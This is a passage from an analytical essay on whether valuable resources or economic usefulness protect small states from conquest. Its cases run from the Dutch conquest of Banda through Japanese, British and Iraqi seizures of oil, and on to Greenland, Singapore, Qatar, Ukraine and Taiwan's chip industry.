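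Both countries eventually cut Germany off. Romania changed sides on 23 August 1944, and Hitler ordered the German troops there to seize the oilfields and install a loyal government in Bucharest. Romanian and Soviet forces drove them out. Sweden closed its Baltic ports to German ships and had stopped its exports to Germany by January 1945. Germany still needed the ore but did not attack. It already had troops in Romania when it attacked there, but invading Sweden would have required divisions that it had lacked even in 1943.

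## Cases in which a valued resource brought conquest

Germany lacked the divisions to attack Sweden when Sweden stopped selling it ore. Other powers have had the forces to seize a resource they wanted, and some have done so.

### Nutmeg without the Bandanese

When Europeans first reached the Banda Islands, in what is now eastern Indonesia, nutmeg trees grew nowhere else. The islanders sold nutmeg, and the mace that surrounds its seed, to merchants from across Asia. Buyers had no substitute, so the Bandanese should have been very safe if being hard to replace protected people.

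The Dutch East India Company wanted to be the only buyer. According to Berends (2020), in *Slavery and the perkeniersstelsel on the Banda Islands in the 1690’s*, the company pressed the islanders to sign agreements to sell to nobody else, but they kept selling to others. The islands could not feed themselves, so giving up the other merchants would have left the Bandanese dependent on the company for food. The Bandanese also ambushed a Dutch delegation in 1609 and killed its admiral. In 1615 the company's directors wrote to Jan Pieterszoon Coen, who later governed its Asian possessions, that it would be wise to conquer the Bandanese, kill or drive out their leaders and bring in new inhabitants.

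Coen conquered the islands in 1621. Japanese mercenaries working for the company beheaded the leading men after days of torture. Berends gives the usual figures of about 15,000 people on the islands before the conquest and only about 1,000 remaining afterwards. The company had killed, enslaved or driven out the rest. The English East India Company also wanted nutmeg and might have helped the islanders. But in 1619 the English and Dutch governments had agreed to give it a third of the spice trade in return for a third of the costs, and it could not pay its share.

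These numbers are uncertain. Hsu (2021), in *The Perkeniersstelsel*, points out that the figure of 15,000 dates from 1599, when the Dutch had only just arrived and relied on interpreters, and that it may include visiting merchants. A Dutch naval blockade may also have reduced the population before 1621. Coen reported 1,200 people killed or captured, and Martinus Sonck, the governor of Banda, reported 1,615. In May 1621 Sonck thought that at most 2,000 were still at large on the main island, but by July he suspected there were more. The Dutch then stopped trying to catch them all and tried to make them flee. Some who escaped returned in 1622, and the company gave them the status of freedmen.

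The evidence is too weak for Hsu's conclusion that these records do not support calling the conquest a massacre or a genocide. The conquerors made the counts during the fighting, and people who died of hunger in the mountains or at sea would not appear in them. If the population was 15,000, Sonck's figures leave more than 11,000 people unaccounted for. The number of deaths is uncertain, but the Bandanese lost their islands.

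The company divided the groves into 68 plots and gave them to former employees, called *perkeniers*, who had to sell it everything they produced at a fixed price. About 25 enslaved people were supposed to work each plot. Roughly 2,200 enslaved people lived on the islands in 1638, and the company kept bringing in more because disease, natural disasters and harsh conditions killed so many.

A large share of the resource's value survived seizure, because nutmeg trees cannot leave when an army invades. Hsu finds that the company had too much nutmeg in most of the first twenty years. Conquest also gave the company the monopoly it had failed to get by treaty. In 1641 it sold nutmeg in Europe for about 53 times what it had paid, compared with less than three times for pepper, which it had to buy in competition with others.

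The company benefited from the Bandanese's skill at picking nutmeg, but it did not need them because other people could do the work well enough. In the 1630s it even tried to move enslaved Bandanese to Batavia, its headquarters on Java, although Hsu reports that they were its most productive workers. The *perkeniers* were in a better position because the company now relied on them for all its nutmeg. They knew this and used it to argue for higher prices and ownership of the land.

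A buyer can depend completely on a place but hardly at all on its inhabitants. The buyer's need protects the inhabitants only if they can do work that the buyer could not get others to do, or could not force the inhabitants to do.

### Oil and the Japanese conquest of the Dutch East Indies

Copeland's most detailed case is Japan, which had almost no oil of its own and bought most of what it used from the United States. In 1940 and 1941 it sent delegations to the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, to ask for much more oil than the colony was willing to sell. Japan tried to take the oil by force after the colony joined the American embargo of 1941.

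The Dutch had prepared to destroy the oil installations. At Balikpapan, on Borneo, the Japanese threatened reprisals if the defenders did so. The defenders wrecked the installations anyway, and the Japanese killed about 80 captives. At Palembang, on Sumatra, Japanese paratroopers landed near the two big refineries in February 1942. They took one largely intact, but the Dutch badly damaged the other.

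The demolitions delayed Japan without denying it the oil. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a group of investigators who examined Japan's war economy after its surrender, compiled these figures for the captured fields, which included smaller ones in British Borneo:

| Year | Output (million barrels) | Share of 1940 output | Shipped to Japan (million barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 65.1 | 100% | n/a |
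| 1942 | 25.9 | 40% | 10.5 |
| 1943 | 49.6 | 76% | 14.5 |
| 1944 | 36.9 | 57% | 5.0 |
| 1945 | 6.5 | 10% | 0 |

Before the war, Japanese planners expected to get only about 2 million barrels of oil from the Dutch East Indies in the first year. They went to war anyway, so a more effective demolition of the oil facilities might not have deterred them. A demolition threat works best against a buyer that would otherwise keep its supply, and Japan had already lost its supply.

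The second column of figures overstates what Japan gained, and the last column understates it. Japanese ships and troops used much of the oil that stayed in the region. But the shipping route to Japan suffered more than the oil fields had during the conquest. American submarines sank so many tankers that by 1945 no oil from the south was reaching Japan.

Japan needed skilled people to restore the oil fields, and it mostly sent its own. In May 1942 an American submarine sank the *Taiyō Maru*, a liner carrying oil technicians to the Indies, and about 800 people died. CEPR's *The economics of the second world war* puts excess deaths on Java under Japanese occupation in 1943–45 at between 1.3 and 2.4 million. The higher figure would be 5.7 per cent of the population.

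### The invasion of Iran by its customer

Britain was already getting Iranian oil when it invaded Iran in August 1941. The British government owned a majority of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which ran the country's oilfields and a huge refinery at Abadan. Foreign ownership made the supplier safer in the earlier example of the factory district, because the buyer got back part of the price, but in Iran it gave Britain valuable property to defend in a country whose government it did not trust.

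Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941. The British feared that German agents in Iran would sabotage the oil industry, or that a German army would come through the Caucasus and take it. Britain and the Soviet Union also wanted to supply the Soviet army over the new Trans-Iranian Railway, which ran from the Persian Gulf to the Caspian Sea. In public they complained mainly about the Germans living in Iran. They invaded together on 25 August, and the Iranian army stopped fighting within days. Reza Shah abdicated in September in favour of his son.

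The British and Soviet invasion of Iran in 1941 gave the Allies the oil and the supply route they wanted. Iranian oil production rose from less than 7 million tons in 1941 to nearly 17 million in 1945, and about a quarter of the American aid sent to the Soviet Union, by weight, went through Iran. The supply route was probably the more urgent reason for a joint invasion, since the Soviet Union did not depend on Iranian oil and Britain could have guarded the southern fields by itself. Britain also wanted to keep the oil fields working and out of German hands.

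Iran remained a state, and in a treaty of January 1942 the occupiers promised to respect its territory and to leave within six months of the end of the war. Britain left on time, but the Soviet Union stayed until May 1946. CEPR notes that the occupying troops' harsh requisitioning contributed to disease and famine, although the death toll is unknown and was probably modest. Sweden had kept German soldiers out, apart from those in transit, by letting Germany use its railways. Iran was weaker, and the two great powers that wanted its railway could reach it from opposite sides.

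### Kuwait's debtor and Kuwait's rescuers

Iraq wanted money. It exported oil itself and was not one of Kuwait's customers, so economic need for Kuwait's supply could not restrain it.

Iraq ended its war with Iran in 1988 owing an estimated $80 billion, more than $10 billion of it to Kuwait. It asked Kuwait to cancel the debt, and Kuwait refused. Iraq also accused Kuwait of pumping more than its agreed quota, which pushed down the price of oil, and of taking oil from a field that lay under both countries. Iraqi officials said that every one-dollar fall in the price of a barrel cost their country a billion dollars a year. Portugal and Switzerland had lent money to warring powers partly to stay on good terms with them, but Kuwait's loans gave Iraq a reason to annex it, because Iraq would then no longer have to repay them.

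Iraq probably had motives besides money. Iraqi governments had claimed Kuwait long before 1990, and Kikuta found that oil discoveries raise the risk of conflict in such disputed territory. Iraq invaded on 2 August 1990 and soon declared Kuwait its nineteenth province.

Iraq then could not sell the oil, because on 6 August the United Nations Security Council banned trade with Iraq and occupied Kuwait. Iraq earned almost nothing from wells that still worked. An embargo can thus reduce the share of an asset's value that survives conquest, even if the asset is undamaged, at least while the embargo holds.

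Oil was also one reason a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq and Kuwait together had about a fifth of the world's known oil reserves, and Iraqi troops now stood on the border of Saudi Arabia, which had even more. In August 1990, President George H. W. Bush told Americans that their jobs and way of life would suffer if Saddam Hussein controlled the world's great oil reserves. Many coalition countries also objected to one member of the United Nations annexing another, but the United States would probably not have sent half a million troops if neither Kuwait nor the surrounding region had oil.

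The coalition drove Iraq out in February 1991. Retreating Iraqi soldiers set fire to more than 600 oil wells, and firefighters put out the last of the fires in November. Kuwait's oil had been a reason for both the invasion and the rescue. The country regained its independence, and its oil output recovered within a few years.

These cases cannot show how often a valuable resource leads to conquest, because this section includes only cases where an invasion took place. It leaves out the 29 years Kuwait spent as an independent oil exporter before Iraq conquered it. It also leaves out Brunei and Qatar, which are small and rich in oil and gas too, and which nobody has conquered since they became independent.

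### How much a conqueror can extract

An occupier could exploit Banda's nutmeg trees and Kuwait's oil wells with few of the inhabitants. An industrial country is worth much less without its workers, so one might expect its people to be safer. Many scholars thought that modern nationalism would make conquering such a country unprofitable, because workers would strike, sabotage machines or do as little as they could.

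The political scientist Peter Liberman tested this. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, examined five occupations:

- Germany in Belgium and Luxembourg, 1914–18
- France and Belgium in Germany's Ruhr and Rhineland, 1923–24
- Japan in its East Asian empire, 1910–45
- Germany in western Europe, 1940–44
- the Soviet Union in eastern Europe, 1945–89

Liberman's measure compares the share of output a conqueror can take from a captured economy with the share it takes from its own. In a hypothetical case, a government at war takes 40 per cent of its own country's output. If it can also take 40 per cent of a conquered country's output, the conquest adds as much to its strength as a part of its homeland with the same output. If it can take only 20 per cent, the conquest adds half as much.

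Liberman found that ruthless occupiers could exploit industrial societies. A conquered country was worth about half as much as a committed ally, an estimate Liberman considered cautious. Economic development even helped the occupier. A richer country has more to take, and people who buy their food with wages are easier to threaten with hunger than farmers who grow it. Modern communications and record-keeping also make the population easier to watch.

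German-occupied western Europe is the strongest evidence that a valued resource can bring conquest. Scherner and White report in *Paying for Hitler's War* that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, and Denmark about a tenth. By 1943 half the French workforce was working for the German war effort. Money from abroad covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs.

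Germany took much of this without openly seizing it. After France surrendered in 1940, Germany left a French government in place at Vichy and charged it 400 million francs a day for the costs of the occupation, far more than the occupation really cost. German officials then used the francs to buy French goods. They also fixed the exchange rate so that a mark bought at least half as much again in France as it should have. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, give the payments by year:

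| Year | French payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

The percentages are somewhat too high, because the GDP figures miss a large black market. They also leave out goods Germany took without paying. Adjusted for inflation, the payments came to 111 per cent of France's output in 1939. After the First World War, the reparations the Allies realistically expected from Germany came to 83 per cent of a year's output. Many Germans thought these unbearable, and Germany defaulted on them.

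Germany could take so much partly because it let French officials and employers keep running the country. The Wilson Quarterly's 2008 summary of the published version of the study quotes its conclusion that the payments were probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact." The payments also had a drawback for Germany, since the French economy shrank as they grew. Liberman blames the decline in production on shortages of raw materials more than on resistance.

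Western Europeans were useful to Germany as workers, which gave most of them some protection from the worst treatment. This did not protect Jews, whom Germany murdered regardless of what work they could do. In the east, Germany mainly wanted land and food. A 1941 German plan envisaged expelling and starving 30 million people in the Soviet Union's grain-producing areas. CEPR notes that Germany never carried out the full plan, but its requisitioning killed about 4 million people. According to the Wilson Center's *Occupied Economies*, plunder in eastern Europe and the Balkans led to partisan warfare and the collapse of normal society, while western economies kept functioning.

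This difference had ideological as well as economic causes. The Nazis regarded Slavs as inferior and planned to destroy their states, and they might have treated the French much worse if they had viewed them the same way. Their policy in the east was also wasteful by their own standards. On average, a person in occupied western Europe contributed far more to the German war economy than a Pole, Ukrainian or Greek, though this was partly because western workers had better factories.

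### Exceptions and objections

Occupiers gained little from Belgium during the First World War or from the Ruhr in the first months of its occupation, and Liberman attributes both failures to a lack of ruthlessness. When French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr in January 1923 to collect coal as reparations, German miners and railwaymen stopped work, and the German government paid them to stay on strike. The occupiers got coal later, after Germany had run out of money and called off the resistance. Occupiers can also fail because the country is too poor or they have too little time to develop what they have taken.

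The people of a small state may be able to protect themselves by refusing to work if the government threatening them fears its own voters or foreign opinion, but refusal may achieve little against a government willing to starve and shoot people.

Brooks objects to how Liberman chose the cases. In each one, the invader had won and held enough territory to start extracting wealth. Countries whose people fight hard are less likely to reach that stage, so the sample probably contains too many populations that were easy to control. Germany extracted a lot from France, but it might have got much less from Britain, which it never managed to invade.

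The Soviet case is the weakest of the five. The Soviet Union extracted a lot from East Germany just after the war, but later subsidised its satellites. Brooks cites a RAND estimate that the costs of the Soviet empire reached 3 per cent of Soviet output in 1980, with nearly two-thirds going to eastern Europe. In 1988 a report put the subsidy at $17 billion a year, which shocked the Soviet prime minister. Liberman answers that the satellites spent more than that on their own armies, which served Soviet security. Brooks doubts that most of those armies would have fought loyally or well.

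There is therefore much better evidence that a conqueror can profit from a few years of wartime exploitation than from decades of rule. Doubts about long-term profit offer a small state little protection, since a government at war may care only about the next few years.

In *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996), the historian Alex Danchev objected more broadly that Liberman defined profit too narrowly, counting what an occupier gained inside the conquered country but not the cost of fighting other countries. Germany's invasion of Belgium in 1914 brought Britain into the war, and Japan's advance into Southeast Asia brought war with the United States. Liberman agreed that such costs made most attempts at expansion unprofitable, so the two disagree mainly about which question matters. For a small state, Liberman's narrower calculation suggests that its factories and workers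 will not necessarily make an occupation unprofitable, and that it may have to rely on other countries to do so.

### Greenland's minerals and its location

American pressure on Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark with about 57,000 people, raises the question of how to tell when a resource is the real motive. Donald Trump proposed buying the island in 2019. In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, he refused to rule out using military or economic force to get it. A year later he threatened tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries that opposed an American takeover. On 21 January 2026, at Davos, he ruled out force. After meeting the head of NATO that day, he dropped the tariff threat and announced the outline of an agreement.

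Greenland has deposits of rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and China dominates the world's supply. In January 2025 Mike Waltz, Donald Trump's incoming national security adviser, said the interest in Greenland was about critical minerals and natural resources. But in December 2025 Trump said the United States needed the island for national security, not for minerals.

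Statements like these are poor evidence, because a politician may rather talk about security than about taking somebody's minerals. The state of the mining industry is better evidence. Greenland had no working rare-earth mine, and the US Geological Survey credited it with 1.5 million tons of reserves, less than the 1.9 million it listed for the United States. Ice covers about four-fifths of the island, no roads connect its towns, and most of the world's capacity to refine rare earths is in China, so annexation would have added little to the supply for many years. American companies could also invest in Greenland without their government owning it. An American-listed company was already buying one of the largest deposits, after US officials had urged its owner not to sell to a Chinese buyer.

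Greenland's location explains more of the American interest in the island. The shortest path for a missile from much of Russia to the United States crosses the Arctic, and the American base at Pituffik, in northwestern Greenland, has a radar to detect such missiles. The island also lies beside the route that Russian submarines take into the Atlantic. But a 1951 agreement with Denmark already let the United States operate bases there, and it could have asked to add radars or soldiers. It kept thousands of troops on the island during the Cold War but had fewer than 200 there by 2025.

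So neither minerals nor location explains why the United States would want to own Greenland rather than just use it. Trump gave another reason in a January 2026 interview with the *New York Times*, saying that ownership was "psychologically needed for success". This motive is closer to that of the non-economic attacker described earlier, who will not settle for a low price or a friendly contract.

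Several European countries sent small groups of soldiers to Greenland that month, and the European Union discussed retaliating against the tariffs. They were defending an ally's territory, and perhaps the principle that allies do not take land from each other. They could have managed without Greenland's main export, seafood.

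## Singapore and other states that made usefulness a policy

Unlike Greenland, some small states have deliberately made themselves useful to stronger powers, and their leaders have said publicly what they hoped to gain. Singapore has done this the longest, and its speeches and budgets show how far its leaders rely on being useful to prevent an attack.

### What Singapore's leaders expect

Singapore is an island city of about 6 million people. When it separated from Malaysia in 1965, many observers expected it to fail. Its first foreign minister, S. Rajaratnam, explained why it had not in his speech "Singapore: Global City" on 6 February 1972. The island had no raw materials, no hinterland and a small home market, but he thought this mattered little for a city that traded with the whole world. Mothership's *After separation, many said that S'pore wouldn't make it* (2025) quotes his conclusion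 that Singapore would survive "because it has established a relationship of interdependence" with the global economy.

Rajaratnam was mainly explaining how Singapore could earn a living. Pessimists had predicted economic decay and political turmoil, and he argued that prosperity had prevented both. That is different from arguing that an enemy would spare the port because the enemy needed it. He admitted that Singapore would collapse if the global economic system did, but thought this unlikely because it would mean the end of world civilisation.

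Later ministers have stressed that the world could easily do without Singapore. In her *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Foreign Affairs* (2024), Sim Ann told parliament that the country had "no intrinsic relevance". She was speaking Mandarin, and in the original she said more bluntly that other countries do not need Singapore to exist. On this view, the government has to keep making the country useful.

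The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, set out the current doctrine in a February 2026 debate, published as *Speeches by MFA Political Office Holders during the Committee Of Supply Debate*. He said that Singapore wants to be "useful, but not made use of". It tries to give every great power a stake in the region, because a balance among them leaves small states more room to choose. American firms have invested more in Singapore than those of the next four countries combined, and China has been its largest goods trading partner for most of the past decade. Balakrishnan rejected relying on one dominant power for protection, which he thought would make Singapore a vassal, and said that the country had never expected anyone else to defend it.

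Balakrishnan also said the benign period of globalisation in which Singapore had prospered was over, and that states were now using economic dependence as a weapon. Rajaratnam had considered the end of the global system almost unthinkable. Trade has not collapsed, however, and Singapore's port handled a record amount of cargo in 2025.

The defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, was more direct on the same day, saying that Singapore could rely only on itself, "not on the security guarantees of anyone else" (*Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing*, 2026). Ministers asking parliament for money have a reason to stress danger, but according to Balakrishnan, Singapore has spent between 3 and 6 per cent of its output on defence for six decades. Its leaders evidently regard usefulness as a source of income and influence, and want an army in case usefulness does not keep them safe.

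### What a conqueror would get

Singapore's trade is worth more than three times its yearly output. Its port handled about 44.7 million standard containers in 2025, more than any other except Shanghai's. Singapore is also the third-largest centre for trading currencies, after London and New York, with nearly 12 per cent of the world total in April 2025. Its fund managers oversaw about 6 trillion Singapore dollars at the end of 2024, most of it from abroad.

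Much of this business could leave quickly. Most of the containers are only changing ships on their way between other countries, so shipping lines could transfer them elsewhere. Foreign clients keep money in Singapore because they trust its courts and expect its government not to take their savings. They would probably try to withdraw it as soon as an invasion seemed likely, as Kuwait's banks did in 1990. Chan describes the country as "air- and sea-locked", because its ships and planes must cross other countries' waters and airspace to reach the open sea. A hostile neighbour could therefore ruin the port without invading. A conqueror would keep the cranes and runways but lose much of the traffic, so the surviving share (s) would be low.

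But customers need Singapore less because they can easily leave. In 2000 Maersk, then the world's largest container line, moved its regional hub to Tanjung Pelepas, a new Malaysian port just across the strait, and took roughly a tenth of Singapore's container traffic with it. Malaysia's two largest ports together still handle fewer containers than Singapore does, so they could not absorb all its business at once. A war would therefore disrupt shipping badly for a while, but other ports could expand over several years, and a foreign government might decide that expanding them was cheaper than fighting to rescue Singapore.

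Singapore's location is harder to replace than its services. The country lies beside the main sea route between the Indian Ocean and the Pacific, and an invader that wanted to control that route would still hold the location after the bankers left.

### The fall of Singapore in 1942

Japan wanted Singapore for its location, because it could not safely ship oil from the Dutch East Indies while an enemy held a base beside the route. Britain had opened a large naval base on the island in 1938 and planned to send a fleet there if Japan threatened its Asian colonies, but when war came, most of the British navy was busy elsewhere. Japan invaded Malaya in December 1941, partly for its rubber and tin, and advanced on Singapore from the north.

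About 80,000 British, Indian and Australian troops surrendered at Singapore on 15 February 1942, the day after Japanese paratroopers landed at Palembang. Japanese soldiers then rounded up Chinese men they suspected of hostility and killed many of them. Estimates of the dead range from about 5,000 to 50,000.

The naval base survived the conquest much better than the trade did. British troops wrecked parts of it before they withdrew, but Japan repaired it and used its huge dry dock for warships until American bombers damaged the dock in 1944. The commercial port lost most of its overseas business, and the inhabitants suffered severe food shortages and inflation.

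Japan's conquest of Singapore in 1942 shows that a great trading port can still attract an invader who has little interest in its trade. The conquest is not a direct test of what independent Singapore does now, because the island was then a British colony and Japan was at war with Britain.

### Sixty years without an attack

No country has attacked Singapore since it settled its conflict with Indonesia in 1966. Its usefulness may be part of the reason, but Singapore has never relied on it alone for protection.

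| Period | Trade and industry | Singapore's own forces | Foreign forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–67 | Regional port | Two infantry battalions | Large British bases |
| 1967–71 | Port and new export factories | First conscripts | British forces withdrawing |
| 1971–90 | Growing global hub | Growing conscript army | Defence arrangements with Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Malaysia |
| Since 1990 | Major global hub | Conscripts and a large reserve | The same arrangements, and American use of bases |

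Male citizens serve full-time for about two years and then join the reserves. According to Chan, the armed forces can call up 250,000 reservists. The defence budget for the 2025 financial year was 23.4 billion Singapore dollars, about 3 per cent of output.

The 1971 arrangements oblige the five countries to consult, but not to fight, if someone attacks Malaysia or Singapore. An agreement with the United States, first signed in 1990 and now running to 2035, lets American ships and aircraft use Singapore's bases, including its main naval base, which can berth an aircraft carrier. An attacker would therefore have to consider the American forces that might be there, even though no treaty commits the United States to defend the island.

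These protections all grew along with the economy. Historians cannot find a period in which Singapore was a rich hub without an army or foreign friends, so they cannot measure the effect of usefulness by itself. Trade also paid for the army, so trade may have protected Singapore indirectly even if no potential attacker cared about losing the port.

Two crises also leave it unclear how much trade protected Singapore. In October 1968 Singapore hanged two Indonesian marines for a bombing that had killed three people. A crowd in Jakarta sacked the Singaporean embassy, but Indonesia did not attack. Trade may have encouraged restraint, but Indonesia's new government also wanted to end its predecessor's quarrels, and British forces were still in Singapore. In August 1991 Malaysia and Indonesia held a joint exercise in which paratroopers landed about 20 kilometres from Singapore on its national day.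 Singapore called up reservists, even though both neighbours did a great deal of business with it.

Indonesia invaded East Timor in December 1975, nine days after a local party had declared it independent. East Timor was poor and traded little, but it also had few soldiers and no foreign protector, and Indonesia feared that a left-wing government would take hold there. The contrast with Singapore therefore does not favour the economic explanation over one in which only the army mattered.

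### Qatar's gas, base and mediation

Qatar, a small monarchy on the Persian Gulf, offers other countries three main services. It exports liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. It hosts Al Udeid, the largest American air base in the region, and mediates between governments and armed groups that will not talk to each other directly.

An earlier dispute showed how narrow the protection from trade can be. In 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut relations with Qatar and closed their borders and airspace to it. The Emirates relied on a Qatari pipeline for a large part of their gas. That need kept the gas flowing throughout the embargo, but the embargo still lasted until January 2021.

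On 9 September 2025 Israel bombed a meeting of Hamas leaders in Doha, Qatar's capital. The attack killed five Hamas members and a Qatari security officer, according to JURIST's *Trump announces formal US commitment to Qatar*. The Hamas leaders were discussing an American-backed ceasefire proposal for Gaza, so Qatar's work as a mediator had brought Israel's targets to the city. Israel did not depend on Qatari gas, and the American base in Qatar did not prevent the attack.

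The United States responded by increasing its commitment to Qatar. President Trump arranged for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to apologise to Qatar, and on 29 September signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (2025). Under the order, the United States is to regard any armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security. It is to respond with "all lawful and appropriate measures", including military ones if necessary, and to plan with Qatar how to respond to an attack.

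The order cites Qatar's hosting of American forces and its mediation as reasons for the pledge, and does not mention gas. This is fairly good evidence of which services Washington wanted to be seen rewarding. The order leaves open what the United States would do, and creates no right enforceable in court. CSIS's *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* calls the guarantee unprecedented for an Arab country, but notes that the next president could easily reverse it. It also says the order would deter further Israeli strikes.

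The next large attack came from Iran. Early in 2026 Qatar and several other governments urged Trump not to start another war, according to the Quincy Institute. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February anyway. Iran then fired on the Gulf monarchies, even though they had refused to let American forces launch attacks from their territory. Qatar stopped producing LNG on 2 March, which removed about 19 per cent of the world's supply, by Wood Mackenzie's estimate.

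On 18 March Israel struck Iran's part of the gas field Iran shares with Qatar, and Iran retaliated against Ras Laffan, where Qatar liquefies its gas. Trump then threatened in a post to destroy all of Iran's part of the field if Iran hit Qatar's LNG plants again. Argus Media's *Trump threatens South Pars as Qatar LNG plant hit again* (2026) reports that Qatar announced another missile attack soon after the post. The missiles may have landed before he posted, so the attack does not prove that Iran ignored the threat.

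Reuters' *Iran Attack Wipes Out 17% of Qatar's LNG Capacity* (2026) puts the lost revenue at $20 billion a year and the repair time at three to five years. ExxonMobil, an American company, owned about a third of each of the two damaged LNG units. Saad al-Kaabi, Qatar's energy minister, said he had never imagined such an attack "in my wildest dreams", as he had thought of the country as a safe haven.

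The political scientist F. Gregory Gause argues that Iran would have attacked the Gulf states even if they had hosted no bases. In *American Bases in the Gulf* (2026) he points out that Iran also hit hotels, airports and a desalination plant. He thinks Iran wanted to hurt the world economy enough to make the United States stop the war. If he is right, Qatar's importance to its gas customers made it a better target, because their losses were part of Iran's aim and Iran did not need to capture or use the gas.

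Gause counts very few attacks by other states on the Gulf monarchies in the three decades after the rescue of Kuwait, and believes American protection worked as a deterrent while the United States was defending the existing order. In his view, deterrence failed when Washington tried to overturn the Iranian government, which then had little reason to hold back. The executive order promised to protect Qatar from attack but gave it no veto over an American war that might provoke one.

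By November the war was in its ninth month. Attacks on ships continued in the Strait of Hormuz, Qatar's only sea route out of the Gulf, and European gas prices were more than double their pre-war level, according to gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026). Rahman's *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began* (2026) reports projected exports of 3.3 million tonnes for the month, still about half the usual amount. The International Monetary Fund expected Qatar's economy to shrink by 15.6 per cent in 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *Qatar locks in US LNG through 2054 as it looks beyond Hormuz* (2026). Nobody had invaded Qatar, and its government was still mediating, but its customers' need for gas had not protected its main industry.

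Qatar has kept its policy of economic usefulness but is adding regional defence to it. In September its foreign ministry spokesman said that the Gulf states could not rely solely on the United States and needed to do more for themselves (CNA, *Qatar says Gulf cannot rely on US alone for security*, 2026). A month later the government was preparing a new regional defence partnership, while still arguing that dialogue and economic ties could bring lasting peace with Iran (Euronews, *Qatar plans new defence partnership and warns of energy crisis 'peak'*, 2026). This brings Qatar closer to Singapore's combination of usefulness and armed strength.

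### Ukraine's minerals agreement

Ukraine is too large to be a small state by most definitions, but it is the weaker side in its war with Russia. It depended heavily on American weapons and intelligence when Trump returned to office in January 2025. Trump wanted something in return, and the Ukrainian government hoped that a share in its minerals would give the United States a reason to keep helping.

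Supporters of an economic agreement between the United States and Ukraine described it as protection for Ukraine. In February 2025 Trump spoke of "automatic security", reasoning that nobody would attack a place where Americans were working. Mike Waltz, then the national security adviser, thought an economic partnership would be the best guarantee Ukraine could hope for. They were promising both that Russia would hold back to avoid harming Americans and that the United States would come to Ukraine's rescue.

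Ukraine and the United States signed the agreement on 30 April 2025. It set up a joint investment fund that they manage as equal partners. Ukraine pays in half the state revenue from new licences for minerals, oil and gas, while income from existing projects stays outside the fund. The United States can count new military aid as its contribution. Ukraine keeps ownership of what is underground and does not have to repay earlier aid. American buyers get a chance to negotiate for the output on market terms.

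The text expresses support for Ukraine's security but does not oblige the United States to defend the country. The pledge to Qatar is a stronger commitment, even though a president can cancel it. Ukraine kept seeking separate security guarantees after the signing, which suggests its leaders did not think the fund provided one.

Russia continued its attacks. In June 2025 its troops captured the site of a large lithium deposit in the Donetsk region. In August its missiles hit a factory in western Ukraine owned by Flex, an electronics manufacturer run from Texas, and injured more than a dozen people. The presence of an American business did not protect the factory, just as ExxonMobil's share did not protect the plants at Ras Laffan.

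The agreement did not make the United States a dependable defender either. It briefly held back some weapons that July and then moved towards selling arms to European allies, who gave them to Ukraine. In November it proposed a peace plan under which Ukraine would give up the part of Donetsk it still held. Without the agreement, American policy might have been even less favourable to Ukraine.

These events are an early test, because the fund had few assets to protect. Each government initially contributed $75 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of the war. New mines usually take many years to open, and many of Ukraine's deposits need new surveys. The United States might care more about a working mine that supplied its factories than about a licence to look for ore.

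A working mine in Ukraine would not necessarily make the United States want to defend the country. In February 2025, before Ukraine had signed a minerals agreement with the United States, Vladimir Putin offered to develop rare earths with American companies, including deposits in the parts of Ukraine that Russia had occupied. An American buyer that cared only about the ore could accept such an offer from whichever side controlled the deposits.

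## Taiwan's chip industry as a deterrent

Taiwan's chip factories are already running and companies all over the world rely on them, whereas Ukraine's agreement with the United States mostly concerned mines that nobody had dug yet. The "silicon shield" is the claim that Taiwan's factories deter China from attacking, or ensure that other countries would defend the island.

The term "silicon shield" comes from Craig Addison, a journalist who had edited a magazine about Asia's electronics industry. In *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, Addison (2000) expected China to hold back because an attack would wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies. He thought that Jiang Zemin, China's president and a former minister of electronics, must know this. He also thought the United States would very probably fight to protect its supply of computer parts, as he believed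 it had fought for Kuwait's oil. Addison published a book on the shield in 2001. Andy Grove, who had run the chipmaker Intel, called the idea "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction", according to the Taipei Times (2009).

In 2000 the shield consisted largely of computers. Taiwan was the third-largest producer of computer hardware, and Addison named the computer makers Acer and Quanta alongside the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Within a few years Taiwanese firms had moved most of their laptop assembly to mainland China, which removed much of the original shield. Today's argument rests on chips.

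TSMC manufactures chips that other companies design. In February 2026 Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, put the island's share of advanced chip production at almost 90 per cent (Focus Taiwan, *Moving 40% of Taiwan chip production to U.S. 'impossible'*, 2026). The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has put it at 95 per cent. The share depends on which chips count as advanced. McCallion's paper for the think tank Defense Priorities, *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (2022), counted the "7-nanometre" generation and anything newer. TSMC made over 92 per cent of those chips, but they were only about 2 per cent of the chip market. That percentage greatly understates their importance, because they include the processors that train and run the leading AI models.

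### What an invader would capture

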